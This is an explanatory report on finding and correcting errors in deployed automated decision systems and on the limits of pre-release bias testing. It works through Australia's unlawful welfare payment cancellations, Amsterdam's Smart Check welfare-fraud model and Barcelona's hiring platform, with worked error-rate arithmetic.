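# Detecting and correcting errors in deployed algorithms, alongside bias testing before release

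## What counts as an error in an automated decision

Governments and companies use software to decide, or to help staff decide, who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a visit from an investigator. Software that makes or materially shapes decisions about people is called an automated decision system. Before releasing one, an organisation may run a bias test, which compares the system's decisions or mistakes across groups such as men and women. Finding and correcting errors after release is a separate task, in which somebody has to notice that live decisions are going wrong, work out why, change the system, and go back to the people it has already affected.

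Official definitions of automated decision systems vary in scope. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers everything from fixed rules to neural networks, including systems that only produce a score or summary for an officer to read before deciding. It excludes software that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because that involves no judgement. This exclusion makes little sense for anyone looking for errors, since a programmer can still get an age check wrong. The European Union's AI Act is narrower, because Recital 12, on the European Commission's site, excludes systems that run only on rules people have written.

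Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a rule-based example. Job seekers on income support must complete tasks such as attending appointments, and those who repeatedly fail enter a penalty zone. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), after a third failure in that zone, an official considers whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official records that there was none, the computer cancels the payment at once.

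In a learned system, a computer derives the rule from past cases. For example, a lender can train a model on former borrowers' repayment histories to estimate each new applicant's chance of default. Other learned systems, such as automated essay graders, imitate human judgement instead of predicting an outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan draw this distinction in their textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* It matters for errors because a system that imitates staff is trained only on their past decisions, which count as correct even when they were mistaken.

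### Error, bias and harm

An error is a decision or output that departs from a stated standard, which may be the facts, the law, or the procedure that staff should have followed. Bias is a systematic difference between groups in decisions or error rates. Harm is a loss to a person. People often use these terms interchangeably, which causes problems because evidence of one may not reveal another.

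Suppose a lender's model turns down Maria because a credit agency has merged her file with that of another woman with the same name. The decision is wrong, and she can prove it with her own documents but not with the lender's overall statistics, since the lender may have treated every other applicant correctly.

Wrong predictions are harder to prove. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a postcode where 80% of residents pay their bills late. A lender that refuses everyone there also refuses the 20% who pay on time, even though every fact in their files may be accurate. The best proof that a refused applicant would have repaid is a repaid loan, but the refusal means there is no loan to repay. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Non-discrimination law barely addresses wrong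 predictions of this kind.

Reviewers cannot detect a gap in error rates between groups from a single decision. Suppose an employer's screening tool rejects 20% of qualified men and 35% of qualified women. Each rejected woman's file looks like an ordinary near miss, and nobody reading it alone could tell whether her sex made a difference. To find the gap, reviewers need records of many decisions, each with the applicant's sex and an independent judgement of whether the applicant was qualified.

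Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. Suppose a council's software grants a discount on water bills to households below an income limit. Parliament raises the limit in April but nobody updates the code, so the software wrongly refuses every household with an income between the old limit and the new one. A bias test that compares results for men and women might miss this error, because the software applies the same outdated limit to everyone. To find it, someone has to compare the code with the current statute.

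Much the same thing happened in Australia. Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel a job seeker's payment once they had found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in that person's circumstances, but neither the software nor the officials' practice changed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that 964 job seekers had lost their payments unlawfully by the time the department paused these cancellations in July 2024.

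Programmers can also introduce errors when they mistranslate a sound policy into code, or when they settle an ambiguity in it themselves and so make policy without authority. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also describe an assessment for state-funded care that asked about foot problems. The assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. The entry was literally true but useless for judging how much care the person needed.

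A system can cause harm even when it works as designed. For example, a housing association's software might send an eviction notice when rent is sixty days late. A tenant who fell behind while she was in hospital could lose her home even though the software read her arrears correctly, the law allowed the notice, and staff followed the procedure. An error log would not record her case, so the association would find it only by checking what happened to tenants afterwards. Her objection would be to the policy itself. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat this as a question of legitimacy, of whether anyone should use such a system at all, and they put it ahead of comparisons between groups. They warn that firms find it relatively easy to equalise decisions across groups without addressing legitimacy.

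An error can also cause no harm. Some of the 964 Australians may have lost nothing, perhaps because they had just found work. The employment department's compensation process will consider whether a person had secured a job, earned too much to qualify, or was receiving a different payment at the time (DEWR, *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025).

In deployed systems, incorrect predictions and harm to protected groups overlap. A pattern that holds for the majority may fail within a minority, so that individual mistakes are concentrated in one group. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) treats incorrect predictions as a separate type of harm for analysis, but acknowledges that in such situations they partly belong under harm to protected groups.

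### Counting wrong flags

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office uses a system that flags applications for investigation. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants. Investigators have checked all 2,000 applications by hand, so the office has the correct answer for every case, known as the ground truth. 100 applications in group A and 400 in group B warrant investigation.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
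| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 360 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Wrongly left alone | 10 | 40 |
| Correctly left alone | 810 | 510 |

The same 90 wrong flags give three different measures, depending on the number that divides them.

| Measure | Wrong flags divided by | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive share | everyone in the group | 90/1,000 = 9% | 90/1,000 = 9% |
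| False positive rate | everyone who warrants no flag | 90/900 = 10% | 90/600 = 15% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | everyone flagged | 90/180 = 50% | 90/450 = 20% |

Applicants who have done nothing wrong are more likely to be investigated in group B, while investigators find something in only half of the flagged files from group A. An office that reports only the false positive share could still truthfully say that the groups are equal. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found the same pattern in a welfare model in Amsterdam. The model wrongly flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants who warranted no investigation and 26% of such Dutch applicants, but its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often.

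If the office retunes its system so that the false positive rate is 10% in both groups, group B has 60 wrong flags instead of 90. If the system still catches the same 360 cases in group B, that group's false positive share drops to 6%, compared with 9% in group A, and about 14% of its flags are wrong, compared with 50% in group A. Equalizing the false positive rates has made the false positive shares unequal and widened the gap in the percentage of flags that are wrong.

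This is arithmetic, and better engineering will not usually remove it. Write *p* for the share of a group that warrants investigation, *t* for the share of those people whom the system flags, and *f* for the false positive rate. Then:

- false positive share = *f*(1 − *p*)
- share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*]

If two groups have the same *t* and *f* but a different *p*, both results differ, except in special cases such as a system that never flags anyone wrongly. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the general result, which was proved independently by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova. When the underlying rates differ, a system cannot in general have equal error rates across groups (separation) and also make equally reliable predictions for each group (sufficiency). An organisation therefore has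 to choose which measure matters for its decision.

Percentages are also less reliable when they are based on few people. If only 20 applicants in group B warranted no flag, one extra mistake would raise the false positive rate by five percentage points. Ferrara warns that such noise produces false alarms about small groups.

Missed cases also count as errors, even when they seem lucky for the applicant, because an overpayment that nobody notices can grow into a debt. The system gets 10% of group A's applications wrong and 13% of group B's. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that a higher overall error rate always disadvantages the group that receives the poorer decisions, and that false positives and false negatives often fail to cancel out even when they are equally common.

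These measures cannot expose an unlawful rule, because they all depend on a correct standard for who should be flagged. If the Australian department had checked its cancellations against its own outdated rule, all 964 could have counted as correct.

### From detection to correction

Different people carry out the five steps needed to correct an error after release. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions article of the AI Act, defines two of their roles, provider and deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A city that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

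| Step | Who usually acts | How it can fail on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Affected person, deployer, outside auditor | Complaints arrive one at a time and nobody connects them |
| Diagnose | Provider and deployer together | Each assumes that the other understands the system |
| Repair the model or rule | Provider; the deployer can suspend use | The fix covers one route to the decision and misses another |
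| Correct past decisions | Deployer, sometimes under a regulator's pressure | New cases come out right and old ones stand |
| Check the repair | Auditor, regulator or deployer | Nobody measures again |

The AI Act, as published on the European Commission's site, assigns part of this work to providers and deployers. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that a high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system presents a risk to people, the provider must also inform the regulator and investigate the causes, together with the deployer if the deployer reported the problem. Article 26 makes deployers responsible for monitoring the system, reporting risks and suspending use. Deployers must also tell people that they are subject to such a system, because otherwise those affected would hardly know what to report.

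Article 20 contains no duty to reopen decisions the system has already made. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but logs kept only for that minimum would not cover the whole of an error that ran for two years, as the Australian one did. An amendment that National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk obligations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the deployers' duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers.

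In Australia, almost every step failed separately. Quality checks at both agencies missed the unlawful cancellations. The cause could have been found from the start. The department's policy team thought its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording implied. By March 2024 the department had draft advice about the legal risk, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, but cancellations continued until 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers.

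The pause did not cover a related provision, under which the system cancelled the payments of 45 more people before the department paused that too on 24 September. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the whole computer system and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. In December 2025, seventeen months after the first pause, DEWR announced the remaining work: human decision-makers as soon as possible, system fixes during 2026, and money for compensation.

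## What a bias test before release can and cannot show

A bias test before release is a forecast. From cases they already have, testers infer how a system will treat people it has yet to score. The argument for checking again after release rests on five premises:

- The test data come from the past.
- Live cases may differ from them.
- Testers compare only the groups they thought of, on the measures they chose.
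- Staff and applicants may change what they do once a system is in use.
- Small groups supply too few cases for a precise estimate.

These premises are not equally strong, and a more careful test would address some of them. Amsterdam's welfare department is a good case to check this against because it tested a model with unusual care, then ran it on real applicants and let journalists examine the results.

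### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the home. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over that first reading. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay it. The city also wanted fewer investigations. Official figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) show that more than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

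Smart Check used 15 features, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a score largely by adding a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff can see what raised it. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

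As its standard of fairness the city picked the false positive share (wrong flags out of everyone in a group), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. It then ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a form of shadow run, in which a system scores real cases but nobody acts on the scores. (Shadow runs often use incoming cases. Amsterdam used old ones.)

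According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city's first model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to flag someone wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to flag a man wrongly than a woman. The city also tested its caseworkers and found the opposite bias, with caseworkers wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

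The team then reweighted the training data, making some files count more than others during training. Suppose the files cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and past investigators judged that 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western applicants warranted investigation. A standard scheme gives each of those 40 files a weight of 1.25 and each of those 60 a weight of 0.83, so that both groups count as 50. It adjusts the remaining files in the opposite direction, lowering the weight of the Western ones and raising the weight of the non-Western ones. In the weighted data, nationality has no overall link with being judged to warrant investigation. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions, but did not try to correct gaps by sex or age.

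The gap by nationality almost disappeared on the measure the city chose. In internal tests, the model's accuracy was also 20% higher than the caseworkers'. The city published its conclusions in a government register of algorithms. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, but it lists the model as out of use.

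In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model in a pilot, a limited release in which the scores affect real people. The model flagged more applicants than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at identifying applications that needed a closer look. Bias also returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social policy, told the council at the end of November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the fall of 2024.) The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

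Published accounts disagree about what caseworkers did during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports, a partner in the same investigation, writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening and left the city with nothing to compare it against. The Algorithm Register entry says that enforcement staff checked each flagged application before investigating it, and that benefits staff could still refer the unflagged ones. If so, people looked at every application, but only after the model had sorted it, so their reviews were not an independent comparison either. The disagreement matters because, without a parallel review, nobody can tell whether caseworkers would have produced the same pattern from that summer's applicants.

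### Could the reversal have been chance?

A 22% excess is stronger evidence when it is based on more people. Lighthouse Reports has put the underlying data online, but its written analysis gives the pilot results as percentages, so the numbers below are assumptions that the real counts should replace.

Suppose that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and that the model's true false positive share was 10% for both. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of gap that chance alone would produce, is then

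√(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 800) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. A gap of 2 points would not be clear evidence of anything, since chance would often produce one that large. The picture changes if the model was wrongly flagging more people overall, because a 22% excess is then a wider gap in points.

| Men wrongly flagged (assumed) | Women, at 22% more | Gap in points | Probability of a gap this large, in either direction, by chance |
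| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12.2% | 2.2 | about 16% |
| 15% | 18.3% | 3.3 | about 8% |
| 20% | 24.4% | 4.4 | about 3% |

So the pilot's evidence on women ranges from weak to fairly good, depending on a number that the ratio leaves out. The true share may well have been towards the bottom of the table, because the pilot flagged too many people in general. Against that, someone who compares eight characteristics, as Lighthouse did, has about one chance in three of finding at least one gap at the 5% level in a perfectly even-handed model, if the comparisons are independent. (They were not. Three of the eight were age cut-offs.)

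A reversal is harder to establish than a gap because it is the difference between two noisy measurements. If the share of people wrongly flagged is 10%, the swing from 14% more wrong flags for men to 22% more for women is about 3.6 points. If the earlier test was as large as the pilot, the standard error of that swing is about 2.1 points. The bias flipped for both nationality and sex, but this supports a real reversal only slightly because both results come from the same 1,600 applications.

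There is another reason to be cautious about all these figures. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse's journalists wrote the tests and city staff ran them. When the staff re-ran parts of the city's own analysis, they could not fully reproduce it, though Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

If the reversal was real, nobody has shown why it happened. One possible cause is the weights, which cancelled a difference between nationalities in old investigation files. If ordinary applicants differ less by nationality than investigated ones did, the same weights overcorrect, and the model flags Dutch applicants too readily. That would not directly explain the change for women. The pattern may instead have come from the people who checked the flags. The reversed bias matched the caseworkers' own bias against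 women and Dutch nationals, and a flag counted as wrong only when a member of staff judged it wrong. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. This was a fair conclusion from 1,600 applications. He and some colleagues wanted around twelve more months of testing, which was about the right length on the assumed figures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points, the city would have needed roughly 3,800 people of each sex, and another year at the pilot's pace would have brought the total to about 8,000. The extra year would also have produced about 640 more wrong flags.

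### Which premises hold up

That the test data came from the past is undeniable, but in Amsterdam much of the damage came from a difference that the developers could have measured. Their training files came from people whom the city had already chosen to investigate, and more than half carried the label "investigation worthy". In ordinary practice caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants. A score learned from the one population does not mean the same thing in the other. Take 50% as the share in the training files and 7% as the true share among ordinary applicants, and assume that the two populations are otherwise alike. For an applicant who scores exactly 0.56, the odds of warranting investigation are

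(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

which is a probability of about 9%, where the training files suggested 56%. To keep the intended meaning, the city would have needed a threshold near 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low, and that raising it would easily have fixed the excess of flags.

The city's fairness measure was just as sensitive to the mix. Lighthouse's percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones in the data behind the first model's results warranted investigation. If the model's false positive rates of 44% and 26% had held among ordinary applicants, with 7% of each group warranting investigation, the false positive shares would have been about 41% and 24%. Non-Dutch applicants would then have been 70% more likely to be wrongly flagged by the same model, compared with about 30% more likely according to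 the reported shares. A tester can do this arithmetic before launch, or avoid needing it by drawing the test sample from ordinary applications.

Other changes are impossible to predict before release. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, finds candidates for employers by searching a commercial platform called TalentClue, and its staff then draw up the shortlists. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Over those years the gap between the shares of men and women who reached a shortlist fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, with no record of anyone retraining a model or trying to close the gap. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which explains part of the fall but would alone have left a gap of more than 3 points. Accurate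 audits in 2017 and 2022 would therefore have produced different results. This supports the premise that live cases differ from test cases, though Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the agency became fairer or the pool of vacancies and candidates changed.

Both cities tested only for the groups and measures they had chosen, but this is mostly a flaw in those particular tests rather than a limit of testing in general. Amsterdam never checked whether its model treated parents differently, though it had the data to do so before the pilot. Lighthouse did check, and found that the first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents and that reweighting by nationality had widened the gap.

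Barcelona's figures show that a single overall comparison can hide gaps between women and men in particular kinds of job. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, 9.00% of women reached the shortlist against 11.87% of men, and for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000 the figures were 7.43% and 9.45%. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall selection rates, of the kind New York City requires for hiring software, would have passed the system. That seems right, although an audit of the same records that also compared rates by working hours and pay would have found the gaps. The records held no information on candidates' skills or experience, so the gaps are not proof of discrimination, and nobody can tell how much the platform, the staff and the pool of candidates each contributed to them.

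Barcelona's data included no candidates aged 55 and over, though people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Data cleaning may have removed them. But if the system really excluded them, comparing outcomes among registered candidates would not reveal it, before or after release. Detecting that requires comparing the people in the system with the population it is supposed to serve.

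A tester also cannot compare every combination of traits. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, warned the city that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Six yes-or-no traits give 64 combinations. If 1,600 applicants were spread evenly across them, each combination would have 25 people. If 10% of applicants were wrongly flagged, that would be two or three people per combination, far too few to compare. Live monitoring adds cases over time, but the number of combinations grows faster than the number of cases as more traits are considered.

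These two cases provide little evidence that people change their behaviour in response to a system, though it is plausible that they do. A caseworker who sees a flag may look harder for a fault, and an applicant who learns that the number of addresses on file affects the score may delay registering a move. Amsterdam planned work instructions and training to stop staff trusting the model too much. But none of the published results measure whether staff or applicants changed their behaviour. In Barcelona the question cannot be answered, because the agency kept no record of the search terms its staff chose or of their reasons for leaving candidates out. An offline test cannot observe such responses, because during the test there are no flags for anyone to respond to.

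Tests on small groups give imprecise estimates, but they can still reveal large gaps. Only 285 of Barcelona's entries concerned people registered as non-binary or other, and ten of those (3.51%) led to a shortlist. At the men's rate of 11.89%, about 34 would have. If the entries were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2% to 6%, still far below the men's rate. The true uncertainty is wider because one person can appear in several entries, and Galdón-Clavell rightly calls the finding indicative. Even so, the gap is large enough to justify an investigation. Modest gaps are much harder to detect in small groups, including after release, at least until enough cases have built up.

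### Objections to learning from live cases

A city that checks its model on live applicants is using them as test subjects. People who need welfare cannot apply elsewhere, and an investigation can delay money they were counting on for rent. The further year that de Koning wanted would have made the city more certain about the model, but part of the burden would have fallen on those 640 people. The public also had little say in the decision. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, complained that councillors heard about the project only in the month when the pilot was due to begin, and that the city was informing them rather than asking for their vote.

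One reply is that caseworkers also make mistakes, and hardly anyone counts them. "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" asks Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant quoted by the Pulitzer Center. This is a good argument for measuring caseworkers' errors, but a weaker one for using an unproven model on applicants, particularly a model whose first version failed its test.

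A better answer is to lower the stakes while the system is on trial. A shadow run on incoming applications would give testers current cases in their natural proportions, and would cost applicants nothing as long as the experts who check the flags have no power to act on what they find. It would probably have exposed Smart Check's low threshold within weeks. The published accounts describe no such run for the reweighted model on new applications before the pilot began. Shadow runs have their own costs and blind spots. Experts have to judge applications twice over, including a sample of the ones the model left alone if anyone is to know what it missed. And because staff never see the scores, the run reveals nothing about how they would use them. To learn that, an organisation needs a pilot, which it can keep small, announce to the people in it, and tie to a rule for stopping that it wrote beforehand.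 (If staff mean to look at the results as they come in, they also need sequential tests, which keep false alarms in check under repeated looks.)

Some critics would not accept a trial of any kind. De Zwart told the journalists that using the model on real people had unfixable problems, and questioned whether a city may use data on past behaviour to judge future behaviour that nobody can predict. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others, wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. The Council pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The arithmetic supports this argument, since 3% of 1,600 applications is 48, while a false positive share of 10% would mean 160 wrong flags. The city could answer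 that it was also looking for honest mistakes that lead to debt, which are more common than fraud.

Monitoring cannot settle this dispute, because the objection would stand even if the errors were shown to fall evenly on all groups. The city's consultation did not settle it either. The Council's earlier comments had led the developers to drop variables, including age, but the city went ahead despite the Council's final objection. A later city guide, openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, credits the Council with "valuable input" and notes that the city discontinued the algorithm, but omits that the Council had asked it to do so.

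Stopping the model did not make the process fair, because it returned applicants to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Council, did not dispute the bias and said the Council had always considered the old process discriminatory. Councillors had raised the matter early on. In October 2020 the city government wrote to the city council in response to a request that asked, among other things, how it prevented bias in handling benefit applications (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). After the pilot, the city government promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times.

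Berkers has a point, but it does not show that the city should have kept the model. Smart Check was no better than caseworkers at finding the right applications, and it sent more people to investigators. Given that record, uncertainty about bias was enough reason to drop it. The city's failure was to stop counting wrong flags by group. It had worked out how to do this, and it could have kept doing it for its caseworkers without an algorithm.

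### What only a test before release can do

Organisations can learn from live errors only after someone has suffered one. If the harm is reversible, as when a lender wrongly delays a loan by a week, an organisation might reasonably accept a few errors in exchange for finding a fault quickly. If software helps to decide whether a child leaves the family home, or which patient receives the only available organ, a correction may come too late. For decisions like these, the test before release is the only chance to prevent the first harm, and a system that cannot pass a demanding test should not be used. Monitoring after release is still worthwhile, but it protects only the people whose cases come later.

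Rare decisions call for the same caution because a small number of cases makes a rise in errors hard to detect. A panel that uses a model in 40 cases a year would expect four errors a year at a 10% error rate, and eight if the rate doubled to 20% after release. A yearly check designed to raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time would miss that doubling in about 44% of years, and people would receive worse decisions for several years before the evidence was solid. Before release, the same panel could run the model on thousands of old cases in an afternoon. A system that makes all its decisions at once, such as one that allocates a city's school places on a single day, leaves no later cases to learn from until the following year.

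Tests before release also allow comparisons that live use does not. Testers can give the same applications to two versions of a model and to a caseworker, whereas in live use each applicant normally gets one decision. Developers can also score pairs of invented applicants who differ in a single feature, including applicants from groups too small to appear in the records. The journalists who obtained Smart Check similarly built a hypothetical welfare recipient to see how the model would score one.

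Without an earlier measurement, staff have little to compare the live results with. Amsterdam could recognise a reversal in 2023 because it had counted wrong flags by sex and nationality in 2022. The city had no such figure for parents, and it was journalists who found the gap.

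## Measuring errors when the right answer is missing or late

To calculate a live system's error rate, an organisation needs the correct answer for each case. It often learns that answer months later, or never. The US Veterans Health Administration, for example, scores more than five million patients every week on their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Staff produce about a dozen more weekly sets of scores before they can fully check the first. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower will default.

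Selective labels completely hide one kind of mistake, such as a lender's wrong refusals. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, points out that employers have the same problem because they see job performance only for the people they hire. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives two examples from the public sector. Courts learn about re-arrests before trial only among defendants they release on bail, and child welfare agencies see some outcomes, such as foster placement, only for families they choose to investigate. The mistakes that remain visible all favor changing the rules in the same direction. For example, a bank manager who sees every bad loan but no wrongly refused borrower has much more reason to tighten the rules than to loosen them.

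Statisticians usually correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to under-represented groups. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, the sample contains no such defendants to weight.

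### What a random audit buys, and what it costs

Suppose a benefits office uses a system that flags 100 of 1,000 claims. Investigators check only those 100 and find 60 overpayments. The office knows that 40% of the flags were wrong, but not how many of the other 900 claims were overpaid.

To find out, it checks 100 of the 900, chosen at random, and finds 3 overpayments, so an estimated 3% of the 900, or 27 claims, are missed overpayments. The 95% range is roughly 6 to 77 claims, because a true rate anywhere between about 0.6% and 8.5% could plausibly produce 3 overpayments in a sample of 100. The system catches an estimated 60 of 87 overpayments, or 69%, but the true figure could be as low as 44% or as high as 91%.

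A larger sample narrows the range. If the office checked 400 claims and found 12 overpayments, the range would be about 14 to 47, or slightly narrower because the reviewers would have seen nearly half the pool. A clean result is weaker evidence than it looks, because finding no overpayments in 100 claims would still be compatible with about 33 missed cases.

The audit mainly burdens the 97 people whose claims were in order. They may never notice a check that means reading a file, but if it means a home visit, the audit has raised the number of needless investigations from 40 to 137. The office can learn more from each check by concentrating on claims that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and weighting the results. Suppose it checks 60 of the 200 highest-scoring unflagged claims and 40 of the remaining 700. Each miss found among the high scorers then represents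 3.3 cases and each miss among the low scorers represents 17.5, so a single miss in the lower group can change the overall estimate substantially.

Comparing groups takes many more cases. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest gap that an audit could detect for a group of a given size. If reviewers checked 50 people from each of two groups and found no missed cases in one, they would need to find six in the other for the difference to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. An audit of this size would therefore miss most gaps worth worrying about, because six cases in 50 is a gap of 12 percentage points.

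In other settings, a random audit requires the organisation to make decisions it believes are wrong. A bank would have to lend to people it expects to default. A hospital would have to hide a model's warnings about randomly chosen patients. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, compare this to a perpetual randomised trial. They accept that it would measure performance accurately, but once doctors rely on a tool, withholding it may put patients at risk.

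Differences between officials can supply some of the missing answers without an experiment. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict colleague would have detained, and their later conduct shows what the strict judge's detainees might have done. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea. The approach cannot help with defendants whom every judge detains. For cases where a judge may have reacted to something missing from the file, such as a defendant's manner in court, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible results instead of a single figure.

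### When the recorded answer is itself doubtful

An organisation can ask experts what the right decision would have been, which is cheaper than finding out what happened. It draws a sample of cases, hides the system's score, has at least two experts judge each file independently, and compares their answers with the system's. This method assumes that the file contains enough information to judge the case and that the experts do not share a bias. Amsterdam's labels probably did not meet the second assumption, because they came from staff who had their own biases.

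*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert review to evaluate predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether the outcome is ever observed. It scores the model against real outcomes where they exist and against expert opinion elsewhere, and keeps the two sets separate because the opinions are imperfect guesses. Other organisations could do the same, since a single combined accuracy figure would hide how much of it depends on those guesses. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling in missing outcomes by using cases on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the agreement comes from knowledge, but experts can also agree because they share a prejudice.

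Many organisations use a proxy, an outcome they can record in place of the one they care about. Courts use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, which assumes that police detect offences at the same rate everywhere. Suppose that 10% of released defendants reoffend in each of two districts, but police catch half of them in the first and a quarter in the second. The recorded reoffending rates would be 5% and 2.5%. A model that correctly gives everyone a 10% risk would appear to overestimate the risk in both districts, especially the second. Retraining it on these records would make it less accurate and cause it to predict a difference between the districts that does not exist.

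The decision can also change the outcome. A hospital model might flag 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without help. If nurses prevent 30 of those cases, the records show that only 20 of the flagged patients deteriorated, so 20% of the flags appear correct instead of 50%. In a simulation by Ansari and colleagues, when the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the recorded share of correct flags was about 65% below its true value, although the model had not changed. A hospital that relied on such records might switch off an effective model because the cases it helped prevent were counted as false alarms.

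Their correction adds back the cases that treatment prevented. In the example, the model reduced deterioration across all 1,000 patients by 3 percentage points and flagged 10% of them, so the true share of correct flags is 20% + 3%/10% = 50%. The 3-point reduction is hard to estimate because analysts need to know how well the treatment works after accounting for every reason doctors had for giving it, and no test can confirm that they have thought of every reason.

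### Estimating errors from the inputs alone

Some methods need no current outcomes. They start from older cases with known answers and estimate how the model would do on today's mix.

Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose a lender's model was wrong for 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and that self-employed people made up 20% of the test data but now make up half of applicants. Weighting the test data to match the new mix raises the expected error rate from 8% to 12.5%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that such methods commonly assume the link between a person's features and the correct answer has stayed the same. A recession that hits self-employed people harder would break this assumption and make the 12.5% estimate too low.

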